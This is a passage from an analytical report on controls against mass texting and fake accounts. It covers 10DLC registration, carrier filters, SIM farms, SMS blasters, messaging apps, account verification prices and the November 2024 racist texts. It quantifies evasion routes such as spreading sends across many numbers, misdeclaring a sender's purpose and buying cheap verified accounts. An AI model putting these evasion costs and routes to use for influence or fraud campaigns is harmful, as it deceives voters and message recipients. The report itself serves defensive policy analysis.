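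2. A vetting service checks these details and gives the organisation a score from 0 to 100.
3. The organisation registers each purpose for which it will send texts. The industry calls each purpose a "campaign", even if it has nothing to do with politics.
4. The carriers set sending limits based on the score and the purpose.
5. The organisation pays for registration and then pays a carrier charge on each text.

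To get a good score, the organisation needs a working website, a matching email address and a tax number that agrees with government records. AI makes it easy to fill a website with convincing text. A tax number is harder to invent, although a new company can get a genuine one.

Registering a purpose takes more work. The *10DLC campaign registration form* from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, requires senders to explain how recipients agreed to receive the texts and usually to include a picture of the sign-up form. Senders must also supply sample messages and the replies people will get if they text HELP or STOP. Links from common shortening services such as Bit.ly are not allowed.

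AWS warns that its vendors review these registrations by hand and take at least four to six weeks. A sender that loses its registration in October might not get another before a November election, but a sender that plans ahead could register several organisations in the spring. The sample messages also don't guarantee what the sender will write later.

### Limits, fees and fines

Telnyx's *10DLC Rate Limits & Throughput*, from another gateway, lists the limits at two of the largest carriers:

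| Sender | AT&T, texts per minute | T-Mobile, texts per day |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 75 to 100 | 4,500 | 200,000 |
| Score of 50 to 74 | 2,400 | 40,000 |
| Score of 25 to 49 | 240 | 10,000 |
| Score of 1 to 24, or no score | 240 | 2,000 |
| Sole proprietor | 15 | 1,000 |

AT&T applies its limit to each registered purpose. T-Mobile applies its limit to the whole organisation. Twilio's *US A2P 10DLC* explains that this limit counts texts sent through every gateway the organisation uses. Verizon publishes no limits and relies on filtering content.

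These limits are an obstacle for an unknown sender. An organisation with no score would need 500 days to text a million T-Mobile customers, while one with a top score could do it in five. Someone would need to register 100 low-scoring organisations to match one top-scoring organisation's daily volume.

The fees are a much smaller obstacle. Twilio charges $4.50 to register an organisation and $41.50 for standard vetting. Telnyx's *10DLC Fees and Charges* lists a further $15 for each review of a purpose and usually $10 a month, with the first three months payable at the start. A sender therefore pays about $91 before its first text, or less than a hundredth of a cent per text if it sends a million.

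The carriers' charges on each text cost more. Bandwidth, also a gateway, lists these rates for sending a standard text in 2026:

| Carrier | Registered sender | Unregistered sender |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 0.35 cents | 1.0 cents |
| T-Mobile | 0.45 cents | 1.2 cents |
| Verizon | 0.45 cents | 1.0 cents |

A million short texts from a registered sender would cost only $3,500 to $4,500 in carrier charges. A long text counts as several, and the sender also pays the gateway's price.

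A reseller's notice, *Pricing and Fees for the A2P 10DLC Service*, said that carriers would completely block unregistered texts after August 31, 2023. But Bandwidth still lists prices for them, including a T-Mobile rate that took effect in December 2024. Either some unregistered texts still get through or carriers charge for texts they block.

T-Mobile also fines senders, and Telnyx passes these fines on to the customer responsible:

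| Violation | Fine |
|---|---|
| Sending from a number without first verifying the right to use it | $10,000 |
| Banned content, from the third notice to the same provider onwards | $10,000 each |
| Phishing and similar fraud | $2,000 |
| Spreading texts over many numbers, or swapping numbers, to avoid controls | $1,000 |
| Other illegal or banned content | $500 to $1,000 |

The list of banned content includes hate speech but not false political claims, though a false claim about voting could count as illegal content if it broke a law. A $1,000 fine for evasion would add only a tenth of a cent per text to a campaign of a million texts. The larger fines may matter more to gateways, which presumably have to pay them when they can't collect from a customer who has vanished, and so have a reason to check who their customers are.

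### Campaign Verify

Political organisations need an additional check from Campaign Verify, a non-partisan non-profit. Bandwidth's *Campaign Verify tokens for political messaging* lists candidates, parties and political action committees (groups that raise and spend money on elections) among those that need it. Companies that send texts for a political committee need it too.

Campaign Verify looks up the organisation's filing with the Federal Election Commission or a state or local election authority. A staff member reviews the request within two business days, according to The Campaign Registry. Campaign Verify then sends a PIN to the email address, phone number or postal address on that filing. Once the organisation enters the PIN, it can generate a token, a code it gives to its gateway as proof of identity. The check costs $95 and lasts for one election cycle. Current tokens are valid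 until the end of January 2027.

The PIN makes it much harder to impersonate a candidate. Anyone can copy a candidate's name, logo and writing style, but an impostor would also need access to the contact details on the candidate's filing.

Carriers have required the token for political texts from ten-digit numbers since 2021. On February 17, 2026, they extended the requirement to toll-free numbers and short codes, which have five or six digits. According to Twilio's error notice *30826*, a toll-free number registered for political use without a valid token can't text US or Canadian phones until the sender completes the check.

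The requirement applies only to organisations in one tax category, and an influence campaign may fall outside it. A covert sender could register as a business or charity and send political texts anyway. Telnyx warns that carriers inspect traffic and fine senders for declaring a false purpose, but carriers first have to notice that the texts don't match the declared purpose. A real committee with a misleading name could also pass, because Campaign Verify checks a sender's identity but not whether the sender is truthful.

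Carriers also give verified political senders generous limits. T-Mobile removes its daily cap on texts they send from ten-digit numbers, and AT&T allows them 4,500 texts a minute whatever their vetting score. This partly makes up for the cost and effort of verification for lawful campaigns. It also lets a genuine committee send misleading texts to voters faster than most businesses can text their customers.

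### How carriers filter texts

A text first goes to the sender's carrier, which stores it, finds out which network serves the recipient and sends it on. The recipient's carrier usually passes it through a firewall, a system that inspects messages before delivery. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, describe how carriers and handset apps use different evidence to filter texts along this path:

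- Routing checks look for forged sender names, inconsistent technical records and grey routes, unofficial paths that avoid the normal controls on bulk texts.
- Volume rules look for too many texts from one sender, while similarity rules look for many near-identical texts.
- Content checks examine the wording and compare links with lists of known malicious sites.
- Apps on the recipient's phone can judge the wording, the link and the sender's number after the text arrives.

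Reports sent to 7726, a service that also exists in the UK, help carriers update these filters. A report may help the carrier block the next text from the same number, but it can't protect the person who filed it.

Firewalls focus on bulk business traffic because most commercial spam and grey-route abuse comes from it. Texts that look like messages between individuals may therefore get less scrutiny, and iMessage and RCS messages don't pass through the firewalls at all.

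### What gets through

Texts that people report show some of what carriers miss. In *An Overview of 7726 User Reports*, Agarwal, Suarez-Tangil and Vasek (2025) studied 1.35 million reports made to one large UK mobile operator from March to July 2024. Removing calls, stand-alone links and duplicates left 530,555 different texts. They sorted these using keywords, virus scanners and the AI model GPT-4o, then checked a sample of the results against their own labels.

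| Type of text | Share of unique texts |
|---|---|
| Scams | 40.27% |
| Spam, mainly unsolicited marketing | 35.12% |
| Unknown, with links that no scanner had flagged | 23.26% |
| One-time passwords | 1.35% |

Nobody can calculate a blocking rate from these figures because they leave out the texts the operator blocked and the unwanted texts nobody reported. If a better filter halved every kind of unwanted text that got through, the percentages would barely change.

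The figures also count each distinct wording once, no matter how many people received it. A scammer who uses AI to write 1,000 versions of a text would therefore add 1,000 to the count if people reported every version.

About 78% of the texts identified as scams had no link. The most common type was the "wrong number" scam, which tries to start a conversation with a friendly message apparently meant for someone else. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that operators are better at blocking texts with links or that scammers are moving away from links.

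This result depends heavily on the unknown texts, all of which had links. If all of them were scams, slightly more than half of all scam texts would have had a link. The safest conclusion is that many harmful texts without links get through. This suggests that influence campaigns would also be hard to filter, since they often don't need links either. But the study can't show how often political deception got through, because all 12 of its named scam types involved fraud.

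Half of the phone numbers that scammers used were still active after 48 days, and 36% after ten weeks. An active number may no longer be sending scams, but operators had not shut down most of the numbers quickly.

Salman and colleagues tested filters that work on the recipient's phone or judge only a message's text. They used spam and harmless messages collected between 2012 and 2024. Every app, online service and open-weight model missed more than 5% of the spam, the benchmark the researchers had chosen:

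| Filter | Spam missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mezo, an Android app | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| VeroSMS, an iPhone app | 23.7% | 13.0% |
| SMS Shield, an iPhone app | 27.4% | 7.9% |
| Plino, an online service | 16.6% | 65.0% |
| OOPSpam, an online service | 68.8% | 0.5% |
| SpamHunter, an online service | 85.4% | 7.9% |
| Seven open-weight models with over 80% accuracy | 9.4% to 31.8% | 0.2% to 13.0% |

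The online services did badly partly because their makers designed them for email and other text, not for phone messages. Mezo did best among the apps, but its 4.1% false-flag rate could be a problem in ordinary use. If ten out of every 1,000 texts were spam, Mezo would catch about nine and flag about 40 harmless texts.

The researchers did not test carrier filters. They sent messages from a new SIM card with no sending history so that network controls would not affect the results. The closest figures for US carriers still come from Timko and Rahman's small 2022 test, in which carriers blocked 25% to 35% of scam texts.

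Filtering by both carriers and apps should work better than either alone. If a carrier blocked 30% of spam and Mezo caught 92% of the rest, only about 6% would reach the user unflagged. The real figure could be higher, because texts that get past a carrier's filter may also be harder for an app to recognise. Only people who install a good app would get the full benefit.

### Whether registration has reduced spam

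There appears to be no independent estimate of how much 10DLC has reduced spam. The public claims come from carriers and vendors. Twilio's *The Shifting Landscape of Business Text Messaging*, for example, predicted that barriers to entry would help eliminate unwanted messages. Twilio sells texting services, and it made this prediction before all the major carriers had introduced 10DLC.

*Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* reviewed 119 papers and found that most research on defences was about machine-learning detection, and less was about controls on the infrastructure that carries texts.

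The same review reports that US losses to text scams rose from $86 million in 2020 to $470 million in 2024. Registration became compulsory during those years, so it did not stop losses from rising. But losses might have risen faster without it, and scammers could use phone numbers that didn't require registration.

The carriers could probably produce a better estimate. User reports can include the sender's number, so carriers could compare reports about gateway numbers before and after the August 2023 deadline. They would also need to check whether the same spam reappeared from ordinary SIM cards or other routes.

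Other countries have tried registering sender IDs, the names or numbers that appear at the top of a text, such as a bank's name in place of a phone number. Singapore has required organisations to register such names since 2023, and Australia has passed a law to create a similar register. A drop in scam texts sent under bank names would not prove that either scheme had worked, because scammers could have switched to mobile numbers.

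Agarwal and colleagues recommend a central register of sender names, run by the regulator. Judging by the UK reports, it could affect roughly 7% of the sender IDs behind scam texts, since only 6,047 of the 87,091 were of the kind that can display a name. About 92% were phone numbers.

A register could still prevent more harm than the 7% suggests, because one name may reach far more people than one SIM card. People may also trust a bank's name more than an unknown number. The benefit would depend on how strictly carriers enforced the register. Some scammers used misspelled names, such as "santandar" for the bank Santander. Carriers would catch these by blocking every unregistered name, but not by protecting only the exact name.

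### The racist texts of November 2024

On November 6, 2024, the day after the US presidential election, Black students, activists and organisers began receiving texts telling them to report to a plantation. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton University project that monitors political violence, found that the texts came from various area codes. The initiative and Axios' *Racist texts barrage Black Americans post-election* (2024) together list 15 affected states.

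The texts soon targeted other groups. Michigan Public's *FBI says hateful texts were also sent to Hispanic and LGBTQ community* (2024) reports that some recipients were told they had been selected for deportation or must report to a re-education camp. Some messages arrived by email. ABC News' *FBI, Justice Department investigating racist mass texts sent following the election* reports that the senders addressed some children by name, although mass texts usually rely on lists of adults, such as campaign donors.

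*Sen. Ossoff Letter Regarding Discriminatory Texts* (Ossoff, 2025), addressed to the Justice Department and the FBI, cites NPR reporting that the sender or senders of the texts used 15 to 20 ten-digit phone numbers. They used free or cheap digital numbers, disguised their locations, quickly abandoned their online accounts and tried several texting systems at once to find weaknesses. Jon Ossoff, a senator from Georgia, argued that these methods showed a knowledge of mass texting more typical of professional criminals than of pranksters.

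One of those services was TextNow, which provides free calls and texts. It told reporters that someone had used one or more of its accounts, and that it had disabled them within an hour of learning about the texts, but by then people had already received the messages. TextNow also found that the texts had travelled through several carriers, so closing its accounts could not stop the whole campaign. Published reports don't establish how many texts went out or how long it took to stop them all.

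10DLC probably didn't help because the senders used accounts meant for personal texting, which don't require an organisation to register. They also didn't necessarily need to send at a suspicious rate. CTIA's guidelines treat up to 1,000 texts a day from one number as typical of private use, so 20 numbers could send 20,000 texts a day without any of them exceeding that figure.

Similarity rules may have struggled too. Alexander, Swenson and Fields (2024) reported in *Racist post-election text messages telling Black Americans to report to plantations* that the texts shared a tone but varied in wording. The Bridging Divides Initiative traced some of the language to racist online forums, including 4chan. The senders could copy the text from a forum, so refusals by AI models would have been little use.

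A filter that looked for the threats themselves might have caught more of the messages. Carriers already ban hate speech in bulk texts, and references to a plantation are unusual enough to stand out. But the filter would have needed to cover personal texts as well as business ones, and it could have blocked texts from people warning their friends about the messages.

Investigators had not publicly identified the sender by the end of January 2025, when McLaughlin's *The shady business of mass texting* (2025) reported that they were still searching. In May, Ossoff urged the Justice Department and the FBI to step up their efforts. A year after the texts, the FBI would not give an update, according to The College Fix's *FBI won’t share updates one year after racist texts*.

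## Text and call routes that avoid carrier checks

The people who sent the racist texts of November 2024 avoided registration by using accounts meant for personal texting. Other senders use equipment that makes bulk traffic look like many ordinary phones. Still others bypass the carrier by imitating a phone mast or sending messages over the internet.

### SIM farms and SIM boxes

A SIM card is the chip that links a phone to a mobile account. A SIM farm is equipment that uses many of these cards, sometimes thousands, to send texts or place calls. Police often call the individual devices SIM boxes.

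Each SIM card has a genuine number, so its traffic enters the network as if from a private phone. The sender does not have to register under 10DLC or go through a text gateway, and with enough cards can stay under the volume limits. At 1,000 texts a day per card, CTIA's figure for private use, 40,000 cards could send 40 million texts a day.

According to TNS, callers often use SIM farms to disguise international calls as local ones, which would get around controls on foreign calls that show domestic numbers. Caller-ID signing does little to stop this, because the number belongs to the SIM card and the call can correctly receive an A-level attestation.

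TNS, which sells call analysis to carriers, estimates that more than 15% of the US calls it tagged as spam were linked to SIM farms, but it does not explain how it made the link. The evidence for British texts is indirect. Agarwal and colleagues found that 92% of the phone numbers behind scam texts were British and suspected that SIM farms were involved, but they could not see the equipment.

In September 2025, the US Secret Service announced it had seized more than 300 SIM servers and 100,000 SIM cards at several sites within 35 miles of New York, where the United Nations General Assembly was meeting. The investigation had begun with anonymous phone threats against senior US officials. An official said the equipment could text everyone in the United States in about 12 minutes.

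That would require each card to send roughly 280 texts a minute, and CTIA's figure for a private person is 15 to 60. A carrier that checked for unusual speed could easily have noticed. At 1,000 texts a day per card, the same equipment would need more than three days to reach everyone. A SIM farm operator therefore has to choose between sending fast and avoiding notice, and one with a deadline may not be able to wait.

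Europol, the European Union's police agency, reported a smaller seizure the following month. Its SIMCARTEL operation seized 1,200 SIM boxes containing 40,000 active SIM cards and led to seven arrests, according to CyberScoop. Investigators linked the network to more than 3,200 fraud cases, with losses of about $5.3 million in Austria and $490,000 in Latvia. Europol also connected it to more than 49 million fake online accounts.

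*SIMCARTEL operation* (Paganini, 2025) describes how the network supplied phone numbers for other people's phishing, investment scams and extortion. Customers of such a service can use a SIM farm without owning one, and the people who keep the equipment take most of the risk of a police raid. Both agencies counted equipment rather than messages, so their figures can't show whether spam fell afterwards.

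### Britain's ban on SIM farms

Britain has tried to make the equipment hard to get. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on April 29, makes it an offence to possess or supply a SIM farm without a good reason. The ban was in force by November 3, according to *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks* (Jackson, 2026).

The law covers any device that can use five or more SIM cards to make calls or exchange messages with phone numbers. The threshold is five because only four companies run mobile networks in Britain, and a device with more than four cards must therefore use at least one network twice, as the Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill 2025* (2025) explains. Broadcasters, public transport operators, phone networks and companies that track freight can have good reasons to own one. Suppliers must check that a buyer has such a reason and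 record the buyer's name and address.

The penalty is a fine, unlimited in England and Wales and up to £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Prosecutors can still use other laws to charge people who commit fraud with the equipment.

In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Vaux of Harrowden, who sat on the parliamentary committee that raised the problem in 2022, supported the ban but doubted that it went far enough. He pointed out that the definition covers only removable SIM cards, while newer phones increasingly use eSIMs, which are built into the phone and activated by software. The government replied that it lacked evidence of a problem with eSIMs and that they were easier to trace. Ministers can add eSIMs later by regulation.

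He also argued that a British ban would have little or no effect on fraudsters abroad, who could still get real British numbers in bulk. He called the checks on bulk SIM buyers "laughably weak", and the first eBay listing he found offered 1,000 pay-as-you-go SIM cards for £999.

This route is cheap. The Home Office found a device with 16 card slots on sale for £1,135.20. If a sender bought that device and the 1,000 cards, and sent 1,000 texts from each card, the equipment would cost about 0.2 pence per text, before network charges. If carriers cut off each card after 100 texts, the sender would need ten times as many cards to send the same million texts, and the cost would rise to about 1.1 pence per text. The price of the device hardly matters at this scale, so carriers could do more to raise the cost by shutting down numbers quickly or making the cards harder to buy in bulk.

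A ban can still increase the sender's risk, especially if carriers help find the equipment. VodafoneThree, a British mobile operator, identified suspected SIM farms on its network and reported them to the National Crime Agency and the City of London Police. *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026) reports eight arrests and the recovery of more than a million stolen card details. The company called the method a proof of concept and did not publish how many suspected farms it found or how many were legitimate.

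The government will struggle to show whether the ban reduces fraud. The Home Office concedes that it doesn't know how many scam texts people try to send, and that other measures against scam texts will be operating at the same time. It plans to count seized devices and prosecutions instead. Those counts would rise if the police worked harder, whether or not people received fewer scams. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2025), which reviews the government's impact assessments, rated the monitoring plans for a group of measures in the bill, including this one, "very weak".

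SIM farm prices would be a useful extra measure of the ban's effect. If the ban works, SIM farms should become more expensive or harder to find in Britain, and researchers can check that without knowing how many scam texts anyone tried to send.

### SMS blasters

An SMS blaster is a portable transmitter that imitates a phone mast. Nearby phones connect to it and receive its texts directly. It exploits 2G, a 1990s mobile standard that does not require a network to prove its identity to the phone.

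This route avoids every text control described so far. The carrier never handles the message, so it can't check the sender's registration, count the texts or read the wording. The sender can also display any name, including a bank's, so a register of sender names would offer no protection.

But the sender has to be physically close to the recipients. In November 2024, Thai police arrested a man they accused of sending nearly a million texts from a van in Bangkok over three days. That is about 330,000 a day, more than the 200,000 that T-Mobile accepts from an ordinary registered business with a top score. Some phones may have received the same text more than once, however. In June 2025, a London court jailed a student for more than a year after he drove an SMS blaster around the city for several days.

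There seems to be no reliable estimate of how common blasters are. Carriers can't count texts that never crossed their networks, and recipients can't easily tell that a text came from a fake mast. Arrests show that criminals use the method in several countries, but not how many the police miss.

Phone makers have the most direct remedy, which is to turn off 2G. Since 2021, Android has let people do this on phones whose hardware supports the setting. Apple's Lockdown Mode, a set of restrictions for people at high risk of hacking, also turns 2G off. Most people have probably never used either setting, and Lockdown Mode disables other features they may want. A phone that still supports 2G can connect to a fake 2G network even after a country closes its real ones. Phone makers could protect many more people by turning 2G off by default where nobody needs it, except for emergency calls.

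### iMessage and RCS

iMessage and RCS messages look much like texts and appear in the same app, but they travel over the internet and so bypass the carrier's firewall. iMessage senders also don't need to register for 10DLC or pay a carrier fee for each message.

Apple runs iMessage and Google runs much of the world's RCS service, so they control these routes instead of the carriers. They can limit or close a sender's account, but they have less access to a message's wording than a carrier has with an ordinary text. End-to-end encryption prevents Apple from reading iMessages on its servers and Google from reading encrypted RCS chats on its own. Filters on the recipient's phone can still examine a message after it arrives.

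Apple also makes links from unknown senders inactive until the recipient replies or saves the sender as a contact. Scammers responded by asking people to reply. The extra step probably reduces the number of victims, but it wouldn't affect a political message with no link.

Google said in October 2025 that it had recently blocked more than 100 million suspicious numbers from using RCS. Like the carriers' totals of blocked texts, this figure doesn't show what share of unwanted senders got through.

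The British reports give only a rough idea of how much fraud uses iMessage. Agarwal and colleagues treated a sender's email address as a sign of iMessage, and email addresses made up about 1% of scam text senders. The true share was probably higher, because iMessage senders can also use phone numbers and the mobile operator had not yet connected Apple's reporting button to its system.

On November 12, 2025, Google also sued 25 unnamed people in a federal court in New York over Lighthouse, a service that sold ready-made phishing websites to scammers. The websites imitated organisations such as the US Postal Service and toll-road operators, and scammers sent people to them through texts, iMessage and RCS. Google said the service had harmed more than a million people in over 120 countries. The next day, Google announced that Lighthouse had shut down.

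The closure was faster than the FCC's blocking of Digital Solutions, which took 17 months. It also affected many senders at once because they all depended on the same supplier. But scammers could buy similar websites from other services, such as Darcula, whose alleged operators Google sued in December 2025. Agarwal and colleagues had already found one of Darcula's campaigns among the British reports from 2024, so it was an established alternative when Lighthouse closed.

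Even a permanent closure would do little against most influence campaigns, because they don't need a fake website that collects card details.

### Whether carrier controls moved the senders

The blaster cases suggest that carriers have made some kinds of bulk fraud harder, particularly texts that pretend to come from a bank. Criminals would have little reason to drive a transmitter around London if they could send the same texts cheaply and safely from a laptop.

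The other routes are weaker evidence because scammers might choose them even if carriers filtered nothing. SIM boxes let callers avoid the charges for connecting international calls, and criminals used them for this long before 10DLC existed. iMessage has no charge per message, and carriers can't read the messages.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow particular scams from one route to another after a carrier introduced a new filter. No public study appears to have done this, and carriers, Apple and Google each hold only part of the data.

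Senders who move away from carrier-checked routes face different drawbacks depending on the route they choose. SIM farms cost little per message, but someone has to hide the equipment. Blasters reach only people nearby, and the operator risks arrest on every trip. Internet messages may cost almost nothing to send, but iMessage reaches only Apple users, and Apple or Google can close the accounts. Carrier controls have therefore probably achieved the most where a blaster is the only remaining option, and the least where senders can switch to iMessage.

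### Political messages

Most of the public evidence about these routes concerns fraud. The clearest political examples come from Russia's war against Ukraine.

| Route | Documented use for fraud | Documented political use |
|---|---|---|
| SIM farms and SIM boxes | SIMCARTEL and the VodafoneThree case | Texts urging Ukrainian officials to surrender |
| Fake phone masts | Bangkok and London | Demoralising texts to Ukrainian soldiers |
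| iMessage and RCS | Lighthouse and Darcula | No clear case of a covert mass campaign |

In March 2022, Ukraine's security service said it had caught a man who relayed calls for Russian forces and sent texts asking Ukrainian security officers and civil servants to surrender. Specialists identified the equipment in the published photographs as a SIM box. In 2017, the Associated Press had reported that Ukrainian soldiers near the front were receiving threatening and demoralising texts, probably from equipment that imitated phone masts.

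The Secret Service linked the equipment seized in New York to threats against officials and to communications with foreign governments, but did not say that anyone had used it to send mass political messages. Some security researchers thought it looked more like an ordinary commercial SIM farm.

A campaign aimed at voters could also use a blaster, and the limited range might even suit it. Someone trying to keep people away from a few polling places needs to reach only the surrounding streets, while a scammer wants as many victims as possible. The carrier would have no record of the texts, so election officials would first hear of them from the voters who received them.

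## Account checks and sending limits on social platforms and messaging apps

Messages sent over the internet bypass the carriers' checks, but each one comes from an account. The company running the service can therefore set a rate limit, a cap on how many messages, posts or forwards one account may send in a given time. Better AI writing doesn't weaken this limit, but a sender can get around it by using many accounts.

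### Why a cap needs an identity check

The most messages a campaign can send is the number of accounts it controls multiplied by the sending limit on each. If a platform halves the limit, the campaign needs twice as many accounts to send the same number of messages, so the limit's effect depends on how much an account costs.

Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone number and ask the user to enter it. Vendors with large stocks of SIM cards will receive that code on a customer's behalf. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) puts the average price of this service at 10 cents for an account on X. With a Japanese number, the average across all platforms is $4.93. Suppose a campaign wants to publish 100,000 posts a day:

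| Daily limit per account | Accounts needed | Cost at 10 cents each | Cost at $4.93 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 posts | 1,000 | $100 | $4,930 |
| 50 posts | 2,000 | $200 | $9,860 |
| 10 posts | 10,000 | $1,000 | $49,300 |

A limit of ten posts a day would annoy many genuine users, yet it would cost the campaign only $1,000 at the lower account price. The accounts would add about 0.03 cents to the cost of each post if they lasted 30 days, or one cent if the platform closed them all after one day. If accounts cost $4.93 each and lasted one day, they would add 49 cents. In the cost formula for delivered messages, a cap lowers the number of messages each identity can send, but this matters little while identities cost a few cents.

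Caps work better on people who need to keep one name. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) recommends limiting submissions without judging their content in fields where AI-written material could overwhelm human reviewers. For example, in 2026 arXiv, a website for research papers, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Unlike people running a covert campaign, researchers want credit for their work, so they have a reason not to spread it over 50 invented names.

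### Phone verification and its price

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the price of verification codes for more than 500 platforms. According to its *Methodology*, the researchers found 17 vendors and focused on the ten with the most web traffic. A program collects prices and stock levels from a few of these vendors, and the index gives more weight to prices backed by more stock. The index is therefore based on asking prices and doesn't measure purchases.

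The team analysed a year of this data, from July 2024 to July 2025, for a paper published in *Science* in December 2025. Average prices varied enormously:

| Country | Average price | Platform | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | TikTok | $0.11 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X | $0.10 |

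The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. If they are right, a government can make fake accounts on its country's numbers more than ten times as expensive as those on American numbers. But someone can register a Facebook account with a cheap Russian number and use it to post about an American election, and most readers won't know. On WhatsApp and Telegram the phone number is visible, so a campaign aimed at Japan has a reason to pay for Japanese numbers. National rules on SIM cards therefore probably protect messaging apps better than social platforms.

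Prices before elections fit this explanation. The team examined prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Verification prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the researchers found no link with elections on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. They think influence campaigns probably increased demand for local numbers. The researchers can't tell from the prices who the buyers were, though, and scammers may also be busier around elections. A 15% rise adds only about 15 cents to the price of a WhatsApp account, so it is more useful as a warning to investigators than as an obstacle to a campaign.

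A cheap code doesn't always produce a working account. When the University of Cambridge team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Virtual numbers, which businesses rent in bulk over the internet, often carry records that identify the supplier, and many platforms now reject them. A number on an ordinary SIM card looks like any other customer's. If a buyer paid 10 cents per attempt, including failures, a working account would cost about 48 cents from the first vendor and about 11 cents from the second.

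Some services don't even make this check. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested age checks on adult websites in Europe. Only one of the 15 operators it examined offered verification by text. That operator accepted a virtual number, then accepted it again within a few minutes.

Reusing numbers also makes fake accounts cheaper than the price of a code suggests. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) calculated the saving in *Identity Amortization* from 2013 and 2014 prices for Google accounts. A code for one account cost 14 cents. A SIM card cost up to 42 cents but could verify at least five accounts, which comes to at most 8.4 cents per account. Anyone who assumed one number per account would have overestimated the cost of fake accounts by a factor of 1.6, or 4.3 if the SIM card cost only 14 cents.

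In the 42-cent case, a limit of three accounts per number would remove the saving, because each account would again cost 14 cents. The limit wouldn't affect someone who needs one account, though it would inconvenience people who legitimately keep several on the same number. Making codes more expensive would be worse, since ordinary users would pay more while a bulk buyer kept using SIM cards. Google limits the number of accounts per phone number but doesn't publish the limit.

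A platform can apply such a limit only to its own accounts. Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge study, said that one SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover the cost of the card on popular services such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit from selling codes for the rest. Making SIM cards harder to get would affect every platform at once. The Cambridge team suggests using its index to track the effect of Britain's ban on SIM farms. Vendors might react as they did when Russia banned people from registering accounts for others. By September 2025, they had stopped selling codes for Russian numbers, but those operating from Russia still sold codes for other countries.

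### Device signals and limits on new accounts

Platforms also look at the device and internet connection behind each account. A phone or browser's combination of settings can identify it, and its IP address shows which network it is using. Fifty accounts created on one phone are suspicious. Vendors route their traffic through mobile networks to disguise where it comes from. Dek said that a failed registration can get an IP address banned on some platforms, which is one reason buyers pay more for codes that work.

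In autumn 2025, researchers working for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Latvia, tested platforms' sign-up checks with a program that tried to open accounts automatically (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, 2026). TikTok and YouTube let the program register without a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software. X and Instagram usually required one, but paid services can solve it. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the accounts immediately. The researchers couldn't automate registration on VKontakte, a Russian social network, because it accepts new users only through its mobile app.

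Fake accounts were still cheap, even though one team's program was blocked. The researchers found Facebook accounts on sale for an average of 8.6 euro cents and Bluesky accounts for 11.6. X accounts cost 1.3 cents and Instagram accounts 0.8 cents, much less than the average price of a verification code for either platform. Vendors may be verifying several accounts with one number, or selling old and poor-quality accounts that they expect to lose soon.

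A platform can also restrict new accounts until they have built up a record. On Reddit, volunteer moderators set these rules for each forum. *Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms as a Countermeasure against Deepfakes* (Khachaturov, Schnyder and Mullins, 2025) reports that smaller forums may require 50 points of "karma", a score based on other users' votes, while the largest often require more than 1,000. Many forums also set a minimum account age. Like the wait for 10DLC registration, these rules mainly hurt campaigns organised at the last minute.

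An operator who can't wait can buy established accounts. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) found 25,404 social media accounts listed on one marketplace, Fameswap, compared with 3,112 that an earlier study found there between 2019 and 2021. The sellers wanted $366.7 million in all, or about $14,400 per account. Actual sale prices seem to be much lower. The 1,590 transactions with a published price totalled $1.16 million, or about $730 each. Part of that price is for the account's followers. Even so, a rule that forced a campaign to buy accounts like these would cost it far more than a phone check does.

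### Removing fake accounts and networks

The NATO centre's researchers also tested what platforms do after fake accounts become active. They published 126 nonpolitical posts from 28 accounts of their own and bought fake reactions to them from commercial vendors. More than 30,000 accounts delivered 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views. The report gives the total cost as €252, although it uses the same figure for a separate test of advertising.

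| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake activity still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (the report gives both) |

The average removal rate was 50%, up from 13% in 2024. This average counts each platform equally, regardless of how many of the fake accounts it hosted.

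The number of accounts removed can also exaggerate the benefit. VKontakte deleted nearly all of the fake accounts but left most of their activity online. The purchased activity also arrived quickly, with about 76% delivered within 72 hours, down from 96% a year earlier. Slower delivery is a sign of better defences, but a campaign in the last days before an election would have finished long before the five-week check.

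Reports from outsiders helped little. No platform removed more than a quarter of the fake accounts that researchers reported. When the researchers showed TikTok a sample of the manipulated posts, it removed the fake activity from those posts but not from the others.

Platforms can remove more accounts at once by looking for links between them, such as shared devices, matching schedules or repeated promotion of the same posts. This threatens a campaign more than closing accounts individually does, because one mistake can lead the platform to remove the entire network.

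AI can make these links harder to find. Cyabra, a company that sells fake-account detection, compared old and new networks for the NATO centre's report. The older accounts mostly interacted with one another, forming a dense, recognisable cluster. Newer ones use AI to fit their comments to the conversation under posts by journalists and influencers, which gives them many connections to real people. Cyabra estimated that 22% of 3,622 profiles discussing a Russian drone incursion into Poland in September 2025 were fake.

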